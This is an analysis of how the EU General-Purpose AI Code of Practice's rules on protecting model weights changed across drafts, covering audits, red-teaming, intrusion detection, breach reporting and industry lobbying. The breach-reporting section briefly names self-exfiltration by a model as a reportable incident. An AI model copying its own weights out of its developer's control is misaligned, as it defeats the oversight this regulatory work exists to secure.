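Testing staff, which Appendix 4.5 of the final Code requires, does not by itself show whether a company's encryption, access rules and sandboxes would stop a thief. From the second draft on, the drafters also wanted companies to attack their own systems, watch them for intruders and hear from outsiders. Measure 12.2 of the European Commission's second draft listed seven such steps as requirements, and the third draft kept six of them as examples. The final Code's security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), made those six steps requirements again, three of them with conditions.

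| Step | Second draft (required) | Third draft (examples) | Final Code (required, or an equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, by an independent party, "as necessary" | Regular, independent, "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Red-teaming | Frequent | Frequent, "as necessary" | Frequent, "as appropriate" |
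| Bug bounties | Yes | "As necessary" | For public-facing endpoints, "as appropriate" |
| Secure channel for outsiders to report flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security whistleblower policy | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Detection tools on computers and networks | Both kinds | One or both kinds | One or both kinds |
| Security team that responds to alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When a company needs an outside reviewer

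The second draft called for an accredited reviewer, one whose competence a recognised body has checked, but did not specify which body. The third draft called for an independent reviewer instead. Its glossary defined independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the final Code keeps that definition. A large audit firm with hundreds of clients would meet it, but a three-person consultancy that earns most of its income from one AI company probably would not.

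The bigger change is that the final Code's objective for these reviews is outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company itself judges whether its expertise is adequate. A leading AI developer employs capable security engineers, so it could reasonably conclude that its expertise is adequate and that it needs no outside review. It would not have to justify the omission, because it would not have departed from a listed control. Appendix 4.5 still requires the company to obtain assurance that its security meets its Security Goal, but the company can provide that assurance itself.

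One argument for this is that outside reviewers need to learn how the company protects its weights, so every review adds to the number of people who know the weak points. Another is that the company's own team may understand its unusual computing clusters better than any consultant.

But the condition requires only expertise, not independence. An expert in-house reviewer may still hesitate to report a problem that would delay a launch, or may miss the same problems as the colleagues who designed the system. The third draft gave companies a standard way to show that they had allocated responsibility for risk properly, which included having an internal audit function independent of the executives. The equivalent passage in Measure 8.1 of the final Code still mentions internal audit but drops the sentence about its independence.

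The drafters set stricter rules for testing what a model can do than for testing whether someone could steal it, which the company can judge alone. Under Appendix 3.5, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, such as helping someone build a weapon, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. A company without outside evaluators must explain why in its Model Report.

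### Testing against the attackers in the Security Goal

Red-teaming is the most direct way to find out whether the security works. In the final Code, it is meant to validate the controls on network and physical access and to find gaps, so the testers should try to walk into a data centre as well as hack into a server. As with encryption, the phrase "as appropriate" gives a company little room to skip red-teaming.

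The Code does not specify how large the tests should be. The weakest outside attackers that a Security Goal can include are about ten professionals working for several months. If "several" means four, that is 40 person-months, compared with about 1.5 for three testers working for two weeks. A company can narrow the gap by giving its testers a head start, such as an employee's password and a map of the network. The test then covers only the later stages of an attack, but those stages determine whether the weights are stolen.

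A single test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system is secure. If there is a way in and each test has a 40 percent chance of finding it, three independent tests would all miss it 22 percent of the time (0.6³). If the same team runs all three with the same methods, the tests are not independent, and the chance of missing it stays closer to 60 percent. This is another reason for a company to bring in outside testers now and then, even if its own are very good.

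The American standards that the final Code dropped included a NIST 800-53 control on using independent assessors.

### Bug bounties and reports from strangers

A bug bounty pays members of the public who find and report security flaws. In the final Code, it covers only "public-facing endpoints", the parts of the system that anyone can reach over the internet, such as the company's website or the service customers use to access the model. Neither earlier draft had this limit.

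Limiting the bounty to public-facing systems has little downside, because no sensible company would invite strangers to probe the servers that hold its weights, and most outsiders can't reach those servers anyway. But a flaw in a public page can open a route further in. Researchers who follow that route leave the area the bounty covers and may get into trouble, but if they stop at the first page, the company may underestimate the flaw. Companies can address this by paying for a flaw according to what it might have led to.

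The final Code also requires, without any qualifier, a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems. This matters for people who find a flaw by accident, including the company's suppliers and customers.

### Detecting an intruder

An output limit that makes a theft take several weeks helps only if someone notices the theft in that time. Two kinds of tool can help detect it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers and flags odd behaviour, such as a text editor that starts reading weight files. An intrusion detection system (IDS) usually monitors network traffic and might flag a server sending data to an unfamiliar address.

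The second draft required both endpoint detection and response (EDR) software and network intrusion detection tools across all company devices and network components. The third draft and the final Code join the two with "and/or", so either is enough. Each has gaps that the other would fill. Network tools may miss an intruder whose encrypted traffic looks like ordinary customer traffic, and some networked equipment, such as cameras and printers, can't run EDR software.

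The final Code also requires a security team to watch for alerts and handle breaches, but it mentions only EDR alerts. Taken literally, this wording would require a company that installed only an IDS to have a team watching for alerts it never receives. The objective, a "timely and effective response to malicious activity", covers all kinds of alert, so a company would have a weak case for using this slip as an excuse to ignore IDS alerts.

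### Employees who report weak security

Often only the employees who work with a control know that it is switched off. The second draft listed clear and public "security whistleblower policies which prohibit retribution" among the required assurance steps. The third draft removed these policies from the security Measures and relied on a separate Commitment, II.13, in which companies promised not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks.

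The final Code has no Commitment against punishing whistleblowers, only the example in Measure 8.3. That example is wider in one respect, because it protects "any person" who passes on information from work for the company, which clearly includes contractors. But a company that punished a whistleblower would lack one sign of a healthy culture, whereas under the third draft it would have broken a specific promise.

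EU law fills most of the gap. The Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, and the final Code does not change the directive's duties. The drafters noted in the third draft that the directive does not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees, but few companies that small could train a systemic-risk model.

An engineer who reports poor security should easily be able to show that it concerns systemic risk, because Appendix 1.3 of the final Code lists vulnerability to model theft and "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" among the sources of such risk.

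### The two security KPIs

The second draft had two security KPIs, both labelled "potential", and neither measured security testing. One set a target of 100 percent for the controls on interfaces (KPI 12.4.1), and the other set the same target for the protection of every copy of the weights (KPI 12.6.1). The draft also repeats KPI 12.6.1 under a Measure on public disclosure, where it makes no sense.

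A percentage is a poor measure of how well a company protects its model weights. A company that protects 495 of its 500 copies scores 99 percent, but a thief needs only one of the other five. The percentage would also have left out any copies the company had lost track of and any interfaces it had not listed.

The drafters dropped the KPIs in the third draft and said that some stakeholders had mistakenly read them as compulsory. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

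Both the second and third drafts required the Model Report to describe the company's mitigations and their limitations. The third draft loosened the duty to compare the model's risk with and without its safety and security mitigations. Companies had to do this only "as appropriate", because the drafters accepted that it may not make sense to remove some mitigations, including security ones. But the third draft tightened the rules on updating the report and on reporting breaches.

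### What the Model Report tells the AI Office

The final Code is the first version to list what the Model Report must contain on security. Measure 7.3 requires the company to state its Security Goal, give its reasons for any alternative controls, and describe every security mitigation it has implemented and how these mitigations meet the goal.

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside security reviews, as long as this respects confidentiality agreements and lets the reviewers control publication. The second and third drafts had similar rules.

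This gives the AI Office a much better basis for judging a company's security than a general account of its mitigations. But the final Code dropped the third draft's requirement to describe the limitations of security mitigations. Measure 7.3 requires this only for safety mitigations. Suppose one of a company's data centres uses older chips that leave the weights exposed in memory. The third draft would have required the company to explain this as a limitation. Under the final Code, the company might describe its strongest data centre in detail and leave out the one with older chips. Measure 7.2 helps a little, because it requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold.

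The list also omits the results of red-teaming, unless an outside firm did the work as part of a security review. A company with its own testers can therefore report that it tests frequently without reporting that the testers broke in.

Measure 10.1 has a similar gap. It requires companies to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations ready for the AI Office for at least ten years after launch, but it covers security mitigations only under a general duty to keep track of processes, measures and key decisions about systemic risk.

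The company owes the AI Office a Model Report only when it places the model on the market, so a model that it uses only internally may never have one, however valuable its weights are to a thief. The AI Office does learn some security plans in advance, because each report must describe, at a high level, any new security mitigations that the company intends to implement for the models of the next six months. The company must also give the AI Office its safety framework, which describes the security planned for each risk tier. The third draft went further, as its assessments of models still in development (Measure II.9.2) also covered the security planned for each one.

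After launch, companies must update the Model Reports for their most capable models, including the security section, at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The second draft had also required risk reviews every six months, but in the third draft the drafters rejected a fixed schedule for updating Model Reports and required updates only after material changes.

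Companies must send the AI Office an unredacted report, except where national security laws require redactions. A complete description of a company's defences would be useful to a thief, so the report needs protection. The second draft required companies to send it through secure channels specified by the AI Office. The final Code mentions such a channel as one option and a public link as another, but a public link would be unsafe for the description of the defences.

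### Reporting a breach

The second draft required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but set no deadline. It used the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention theft of a model's weights, so a company would have had to report a theft only once the thief had used the model to cause one of those harms, unless the theft itself counted as harm to property.

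The third draft closed this gap by adapting the deadlines that the Act sets for high-risk AI systems and adding a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity incident or the exfiltration of model weights. The final Code keeps the five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", including theft of the weights by a person and self-exfiltration by the model. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health.

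In the third draft, the five-day reporting period started when the company became aware of the incident, but in the final Code it starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose a company finds an intruder on one of its servers on 1 March and learns on 9 March that the intruder opened a checkpoint there. Read strictly, the third draft would have required a report by 6 March, while the final Code would require one by 14 March.

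A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved also triggers the duty, so a company that already knew the server held weights would have little reason to wait for proof. The text is unclear on whether suspicion starts the five-day period.

The first report must cover, as far as the company knows, the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so by 11 April in this example. It must send a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Nobody can take back a copied file, but the glossary still counts an incident as resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining systemic risk.

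Companies must keep their records of incidents for at least five years, compared with three in the third draft and one in the second.

A failed attempt to steal model weights does not trigger the five-day report. The Code calls this a near miss, and the AI Office would learn of it mainly if it undermined the company's case that the risks are acceptable, because the company would then have to update its Model Report. Repeated failed attempts by the same group might be the best warning the AI Office could get that someone wants to steal a particular model, but that warning could arrive late or not at all.

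The Act's definition of a serious incident has stayed the same, so a provider that has not signed the Code could argue that it has no duty to report the theft of model weights in itself.

### What the public can read

All three later texts limit what companies publish about security, since detailed descriptions would help attackers. The second draft required every company to publish its framework and its Model Reports, or similar documents, but Measure 12.7 limited the security details to those that would not weaken the defences. The drafters dropped this general duty in the third draft to align the Code better with the Act. Companies had to publish only where this was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but in those cases Measure II.7.7 required "the greatest level of detail possible" about security that was still safe to reveal.

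The final Code keeps the narrower duty but no longer requires detail. Where publication is necessary, companies need only publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the mitigations. Both earlier drafts required companies to weigh sensitive commercial information against the benefit to society before removing it, but the final Code lets them remove it without doing so.

Publishing the Security Goal would probably do little harm, because it describes the attackers a company plans for and not its defences. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it that a company has not planned for such an attacker, but the service could also find that out by attempting an attack. Publication would let customers, researchers and insurers compare companies, and a company would find a modest goal harder to defend in public than in a confidential report.

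### Requests from the Commission

The Commission has also been able to make binding requests for information since August 2026, when the grace period described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) ended. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer.

The AI Office could use its legal power to request information to fill most of the gaps in the Model Report. It could ask for red-team results, the known weaknesses of each data centre, or a company's reasons for considering its own experts adequate to review its security. The second and third drafts would have committed companies to clarifying their documents on request, including in interviews. Commitment 10 of the final Code mentions only documents and information, which makes the legal power more important.

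The AI Office can also send requests to providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. These companies never promised to write a Security Goal or a Model Report, so a request may be the AI Office's main way to learn how they protect their weights.

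## What companies, civil society and security researchers asked for

The drafters credited outside comments for several changes to the security rules, but most of those comments are not public. Hundreds of people and organisations answered the surveys on the first two drafts, but only a small number published their answers. The published answers come mainly from large companies, trade associations and campaign groups, and few discuss model weights.

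In their notes on the security rules, the drafters referred to feedback in general and did not name the respondents, so it is hard to tell who influenced what. If a company asked the drafters to remove a control and the next draft omitted it, the company may have persuaded them, but many others may have asked for the same thing, or the drafters may have changed their minds unprompted.

### How comments reached the drafters

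The surveys were the main channel for written feedback. The trade association ACT (2024) published its answers to the survey on the first draft. These show that respondents stated what kind of organisation they were, including whether they were a model provider or acting for one. They also listed their working groups and chose which sections to comment on. The drafters could therefore separate providers' comments on security from everyone else's, but outsiders can't.

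Participants also discussed each draft in the working groups they had chosen when they registered. Those who joined the group that dealt with security weren't necessarily focused on model weights. For example, one participant in Working Groups 2 and 3 published suggestions on the third draft that are mostly about people with disabilities and public infrastructure (*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*).

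Model providers had their own workshops, which CSIS described in November 2024 as a fifth group where they could discuss directly with the AI Office whether the proposed measures were feasible. CSIS predicted that the frankest exchanges would happen there, and that the other four groups might matter less as a result.

In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs also list meetings with the member states' representatives on the AI Board and with the European Parliament. Companies could lobby these people too. Some of this lobbying is on record in Germany, where the public register of lobbyists includes papers that companies sent to ministries and members of parliament.

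Google's German subsidiary sent out six papers on the Code between October 2024 and February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). One of them, a 102-page paper, went to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the deadline for comments on the second draft, so it may have been Google's answer to the survey. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists seven papers on the AI Act from Microsoft's German subsidiary.

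The best public evidence of what providers wanted on security comes from this register, so it is skewed towards two very large companies and the arguments they thought would persuade a government.

### Comments on the first draft

The drafters chose SL3 for the second draft after commenters on the first asked for more concrete mitigations. The drafters did not say who these commenters were or whether any had suggested SL3.

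In a comment published as an essay in Hyperdimensional, policy writers Dean Ball and Miles Brundage said the first draft thoughtfully raised many of the most important questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights non-profit, was concerned about small companies and collaborative open-source projects with limited resources. It also criticised the draft for listing bias and discrimination last among its risks and treating them narrowly.

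CDT's concern about open-source projects applies to weight security only before a model is released. If 200 volunteers at 30 universities train a large model together and intend to publish it, dozens of them may need to open the checkpoints before release, and nobody has the authority to check their backgrounds. A company with its own building and security team would find the same rules much easier to follow.

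### Model providers on the second draft

The most detailed published criticism of the security rules is in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a seven-page paper marked confidential. Several model providers, not named in the paper, endorsed it. Google's subsidiary sent it to the German digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft came out. The companies addressed the chairs and the AI Office in the text, so the drafters probably received it too.

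The companies called Commitment 12, on security, an "overly prescriptive approach to cybersecurity" that needed significant revision. They objected to the controls but did not ask for a higher or lower level of protection, and they never mentioned SL3 or RAND.

| What the companies wanted | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Measures 12.3 (stored weights) and 12.4 (access) | Both kept, with the controls as examples | Both kept, with the controls required unless the company has an equivalent |
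| Security goals based on outcomes | SL3 as a binding goal | A goal that each company sets |
| No compulsory storage on dedicated devices | An example | Not listed |
| Clearer terms than "algorithmic insights" | Still covered, as one kind of associated asset | Not covered |
| No disclosure of where companies store weights | A "secure internal registry" | A "secure internal registry" |
| Concrete guidelines on confidential computing, or no requirement | "If feasible" | "As appropriate" |

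The drafters gave a reason for only one of these changes. They said they adopted the outcome-based approach in the third draft because of feedback on how prescriptive the security measures were. The companies' paper could be part of the feedback they meant, but so could many others.

The second draft asked companies to keep a registry of where weights were stored, but didn't require them to publish it. The companies still warned that disclosing the locations would create physical and digital security risks. The drafters then added the words "secure internal" to the description of the registry. They may have wanted to reassure the companies or to prevent thieves from reading the list.

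The companies gave several arguments for removing the two Measures. Their main one was that existing intellectual property rules already cover model weights, and that legislators should update those rules if they fall short. But those rules protect the owner, who can sue a thief only if it can identify them and they live in a country whose courts will cooperate. Article 55 is meant to protect everyone else from what the thief might do with the model.

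The difference affects how much a company will spend. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a theft would cost a company €200 million in lost business and the public another €2 billion, and that better security would reduce the chance of theft from 5 to 2 percent a year. The improvement would save the company an average of €6 million a year (3 percent of €200 million), and the company and the public together €66 million. If it costs €20 million a year, it is worth having overall, but the company has no commercial reason to buy it. Some companies may care about the public harm anyway, but intellectual property law does nothing to close this gap.

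The companies also called the controls untested and said they conflicted with European AI security standards. "Untested" is a reasonable description of confidential computing across thousands of connected chips, but not of encryption, hardware keys or access reviews, which banks have used for years. The companies did not say which standards they meant. According to CSIS, the European standards bodies were still writing the AI Act's harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the end of 2024, so a conflict with those would have been hard to demonstrate.

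Their objection to requiring dedicated devices was more convincing. If a rule sets the result companies must achieve and also specifies how they must arrange their servers, they can't use a better arrangement.

In the paper, the companies objected to promising to follow AI Office guidance that did not exist yet. Under the final Code, Signatories still accept that they must interpret the safety chapter in accordance with any such guidance, which remains the most obvious way to tighten the security rules in future.

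### Microsoft and technical standards

On 10 February 2025 Microsoft's subsidiary sent the German economy ministry a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Microsoft asked the drafters to replace the detailed rules on stored weights with measures based on risk and outcomes, to distinguish between assets by risk, and to refer to technical standards for the details wherever feasible.

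Microsoft's examples included four that the second draft already cited: ISO 27001, the two NIST catalogues and INCITS 359-2004. It added standards on cloud security (ISO 27017) and on how companies handle reports of security flaws and fix them (ISO 29147 and ISO 30111). It also mentioned the standards of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM chip.

The third draft included much of what Microsoft had asked for. It set an outcome for companies to achieve, turned the controls into examples and required companies to follow up-to-date standards. Four months later, the final Code kept the outcome but made the controls requirements again, though with a right to use alternatives, and removed the standards from the security appendices.

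The third draft required SL3 for training code and algorithmic insights as well as for weights, without distinguishing between them as Microsoft had asked. The final Code dropped everything except the weights, which went further than Microsoft's request in this paper.

Google was blunter in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page document it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, where it warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". "Dangerous" may refer to the companies' argument in the joint paper that some parts of the Code would make models easier to steal.

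### The dispute over outside access

The companies used the phrase "red line" only once in the joint paper, about giving outside evaluators access to their models. They objected to Measure 10.9 of the second draft, on "grey-box" and "white-box" access, and to Measure 16.2, on "non-restrictive" access. Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of a model's internal workings, such as the probabilities used to select each word. White-box access lets an evaluator see everything, including the weights. The companies wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives answers.

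They argued that deeper access could introduce serious vulnerabilities and contradict the drafters' own rules on security. This argument has some merit, because if a company protects its weights to SL3 and then sends copies to three small testing firms, a thief will target the firm with the weakest security. Testing firms are usually much smaller than AI companies, and few could afford SL3.

But the possibility of theft is also a reason to give evaluators deeper access. A thief can retrain a stolen model, so evaluators must be able to do something similar to learn how harmful a stolen copy would be. Evaluators who can only send questions through the public interface mostly learn how well the model's refusals work.

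Both sides could get most of what they want if evaluators work on hardware that the company controls, where they can study and modify the model without the weights leaving. The final Code permits this arrangement and requires appropriate security and background checks for people who get deeper access. It doesn't limit evaluators to an API, although the companies had called that limit a red line, and Google and Microsoft still signed it.

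### Whether outside assessment should be compulsory

Companies and campaigners also disagreed about whether outside assessment of a model should be required. In the joint paper, the providers wanted it to remain optional, with the Code encouraging it only when a company lacked the expertise to assess the model itself and could not show that the model posed no additional risk.

Microsoft repeated the request in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which went to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025. It pointed out that Recital 114 of the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It also argued that there were few expert assessors and no established way to tell whether an external test was valid.

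The Future of Life Institute wanted the Code to require review by qualified and independent third parties, according to the 30 June 2025 version of its register entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

The campaigners mostly got what they asked for on tests of what a model can do. The final Code requires independent evaluators, except for models similar to a safe one and for companies that can't find any evaluators. Microsoft had asked for exceptions like these. The one for similar models, at least, was already in the third draft, so Microsoft's April paper can't have caused it. Microsoft also proposed requiring outside evaluators only when a company lacks internal expertise, but the rules on evaluating models don't include that condition.

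That condition does appear in the security rules. Appendix 4.5 of the final Code requires companies to get outside validation of their security "if internal expertise is inadequate", which is close to the wording providers had proposed for model assessments. The third draft had not made security reviews depend on expertise. The published texts don't show whether the drafters took the idea from the providers or thought of it themselves.

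### Companies on the third draft

The third draft built its security rules around SL3, and its comment period was the last before the final Code. Microsoft's five pages of comments on that draft don't mention SL3, the RAND report or the controls on weights.

Other industry groups also seem to have been more worried about different issues. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that tech industry bodies still saw serious problems with copyright, transparency and "burdensome" outside risk assessments. In April 2025, a group of digital associations published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, asking for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, the twelve signatories called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step that still required too much reporting.

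Microsoft's silence may mean that it was already close to SL3, or that it was satisfied that the controls were now only examples. It may also have raised the subject in a provider workshop closed to the public. Microsoft's published papers do not explain the removal of SL3, the biggest change in the final Code.

Microsoft did ask the drafters to remove Measure II.9.2, which would have required companies to report on the risks of models still in development, including whether their planned security was good enough. Companies would have had to submit this information four weeks after first notifying the Commission of the model. Microsoft complained that training would usually be unfinished by then, so the information would be incomplete and misleading. It proposed moving the useful parts into the safety framework and the Model Report.

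The final Code does almost exactly this. It has no equivalent of Measure II.9.2, and the framework and the Model Report cover planned security instead.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the third draft's "mechanism for pre-deployment information sharing" and hoped the drafters would make it more robust. She didn't cite a measure by number, but II.9.2 fits the description. The drafters instead moved towards Microsoft's position on this point, though they didn't say Microsoft was the reason.

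Microsoft's arguments about timing were stronger for safety tests than for security. A company can't know in advance how its model will score on a biology test, but it knows where it will store the checkpoints and who will be able to open them. If its security is too weak, the AI Office needs to find out before training ends, because a thief could have stolen the weights by then.

Microsoft also asked the drafters to make reporting "near-misses" voluntary, because the Act covers only confirmed incidents and the term's scope was unclear. Under the final Code, a failed attempt to steal weights doesn't trigger an incident report. The drafters did not adopt Microsoft's suggestion to merge the security Commitment with others on risk.

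The German internet industry association eco also warned in its *Position Paper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2025) that detailed disclosures could help attackers find vulnerabilities. The drafters had already limited what companies had to publish about security, and the final Code limited it further.

### Small companies

The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, disputed the claim that the third draft's safety and security section was friendly to newcomers. It expected compliance to require significant money and staff, and asked the AI Office to assess the costs and simplify the process for smaller firms.

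Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, disagreed with the whole idea. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act* (2025), she wrote, "What matters is the scale of the harms, not the provider." She thought nobody should take on a project without the resources to cover its liabilities.

Bryson's argument seems right for weight security. A dangerous model is as useful to a criminal whether it was stolen from a company of forty people or forty thousand, and the smaller company may even be an easier target.

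The final Code partly reflects both positions. In its recitals, Signatories accept that small and medium-sized companies should be able to comply in simplified ways, "as proportionate". But Commitment 6 has no exemption based on company size. Its only exemption depends on how the model's capabilities compare with those of models anyone can download, which is closer to Bryson's principle.

### What campaigners and researchers said about security

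Marcus had mixed views on the third draft. She considered its safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first draft, because it covered fewer risks and had apparently cut back protection for whistleblowers. She also thought the Code largely restated what companies already did or had promised, and so would serve more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. Stelling and colleagues' comparison of the third draft with company documents supports this second criticism.

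Her criticism fits the security rules less well than the others. The third draft was much stronger on security than the first, which set no required security level. She also argued that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what companies spend on computing, but she was referring to testing, monitoring and transparency. She did not include protection against theft, which may cost more than all three.

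Many civil society groups were mainly concerned about fundamental rights. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), they protested that the third draft had moved risks to these rights onto an optional list. As a result, companies could avoid giving other developers information about risks they had not selected. The model providers had made a similar request in their joint paper, which asked for large-scale discrimination to be taken off the list of systemic risks.

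In the public record, companies and campaigners argued about discrimination but hardly at all about securing model weights. Companies published detailed objections to the security controls, and no campaign group seems to have defended those controls in comparable detail, though some may have done so in the surveys or working groups.

The researcher Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that complying with the draft's most demanding requirements was "(mostly) feasible for big companies", though he added that this didn't mean all was well. He was assessing the whole draft, but it required both protection in line with SL3 and every control on the lists, so his view is some evidence that the security rules were achievable.

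None of these researchers helped write the RAND report. Someone who did could have explained whether SL3 was a sensible minimum for every systemic-risk model, and whether a goal that each company sets for itself could serve the same purpose.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that campaign against corporate influence, published an investigation of the drafting process in 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, they concluded that large technology companies, particularly American ones, had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code, and that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

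Model providers made up 4 percent of the participants at the start, but they had workshops with the drafters that the other participants did not. The chairs listed these workshops in each draft, but what the companies asked for there is not publicly known. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) describes conflicting interests and growing political pressure around the second draft.

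There is a decent argument for holding separate workshops with companies, particularly on security. Only a few companies know what it costs to protect weights while a model runs on thousands of chips, and it would be unwise for them to describe the gaps in their defences at a meeting of a thousand people. The drafters needed that information, and a private meeting was probably the only way to get it. But the AI Office could have published a summary of the companies' requests without revealing how any company protects its weights.

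In the statement they issued with the final Code, the chairs did not answer the complaint, but described the safety chapter as the result of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. Not every outside group felt shut out. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had taken part since September 2024, welcomed "the openness", apparently of the drafters, in the introduction to its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). Google told the German finance ministry that members of civil society were leading the working groups.

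The security rules are a poor test of the complaint about privileged access. The providers got only some of what they had publicly asked for. Privileged access could explain those successes, but so could the fact that almost nobody was publicly asking for the opposite. Records of the workshops would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether unpublished texts circulated

The public had no chance to comment on the Security Goal or the exemption for less capable models before they were final, because the drafters did not publish another draft. If some companies saw these provisions before July, they had an important advantage.

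There are only hints that the final Code leaked before it was published on 10 July 2025. Christian Frank, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, gave a presentation two days earlier, *GPAI launch 2 August 2025* (Frank, 2025). Its contents list includes a "Protocol" of 3 July on the Commission's planned guidelines, and others on the Code's transparency, copyright and systemic-risk obligations. German lawyers often use "protocol" to mean the minutes of a meeting, so these may have been notes from a briefing rather than a leaked text.

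Microsoft's subsidiary also sent the German economy ministry an eight-page paper on 6 June and a three-page paper on 23 June, both filed under the AI Act. The company could have been reacting to a new draft, but could equally have been repeating its comments on the third draft or writing about another part of the Act. Neither hint shows that anyone outside the drafting team saw the new security commitment early.

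### Who signed and who refused

On the day the final Code was published, the German digital association Bitkom (2025) said it was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the Act, but still too bureaucratic, with broad and vague testing duties.

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing. The European Commission's (2025) list of 4 August also included much smaller firms, such as Pleias and Virtuo Turing. These firms probably don't have a systemic-risk model, and the security commitment does not apply to them unless they develop one. The number of Signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have promised to protect their weights.

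Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on weights. It has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. xAI was the only company to sign a single chapter, and its choice suggests that the rules on weights were not the part of the Code that put companies off.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that it created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act. He did not mention security or model weights.

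The complaint about scope would be weak against Commitment 6, because Article 55 explicitly requires cybersecurity for systemic-risk models, and the Commitment repeats the Article's phrase "an adequate level". Meta also had less reason than its competitors to object, because it was then publishing the weights of its main models and would have had to protect them only until release.
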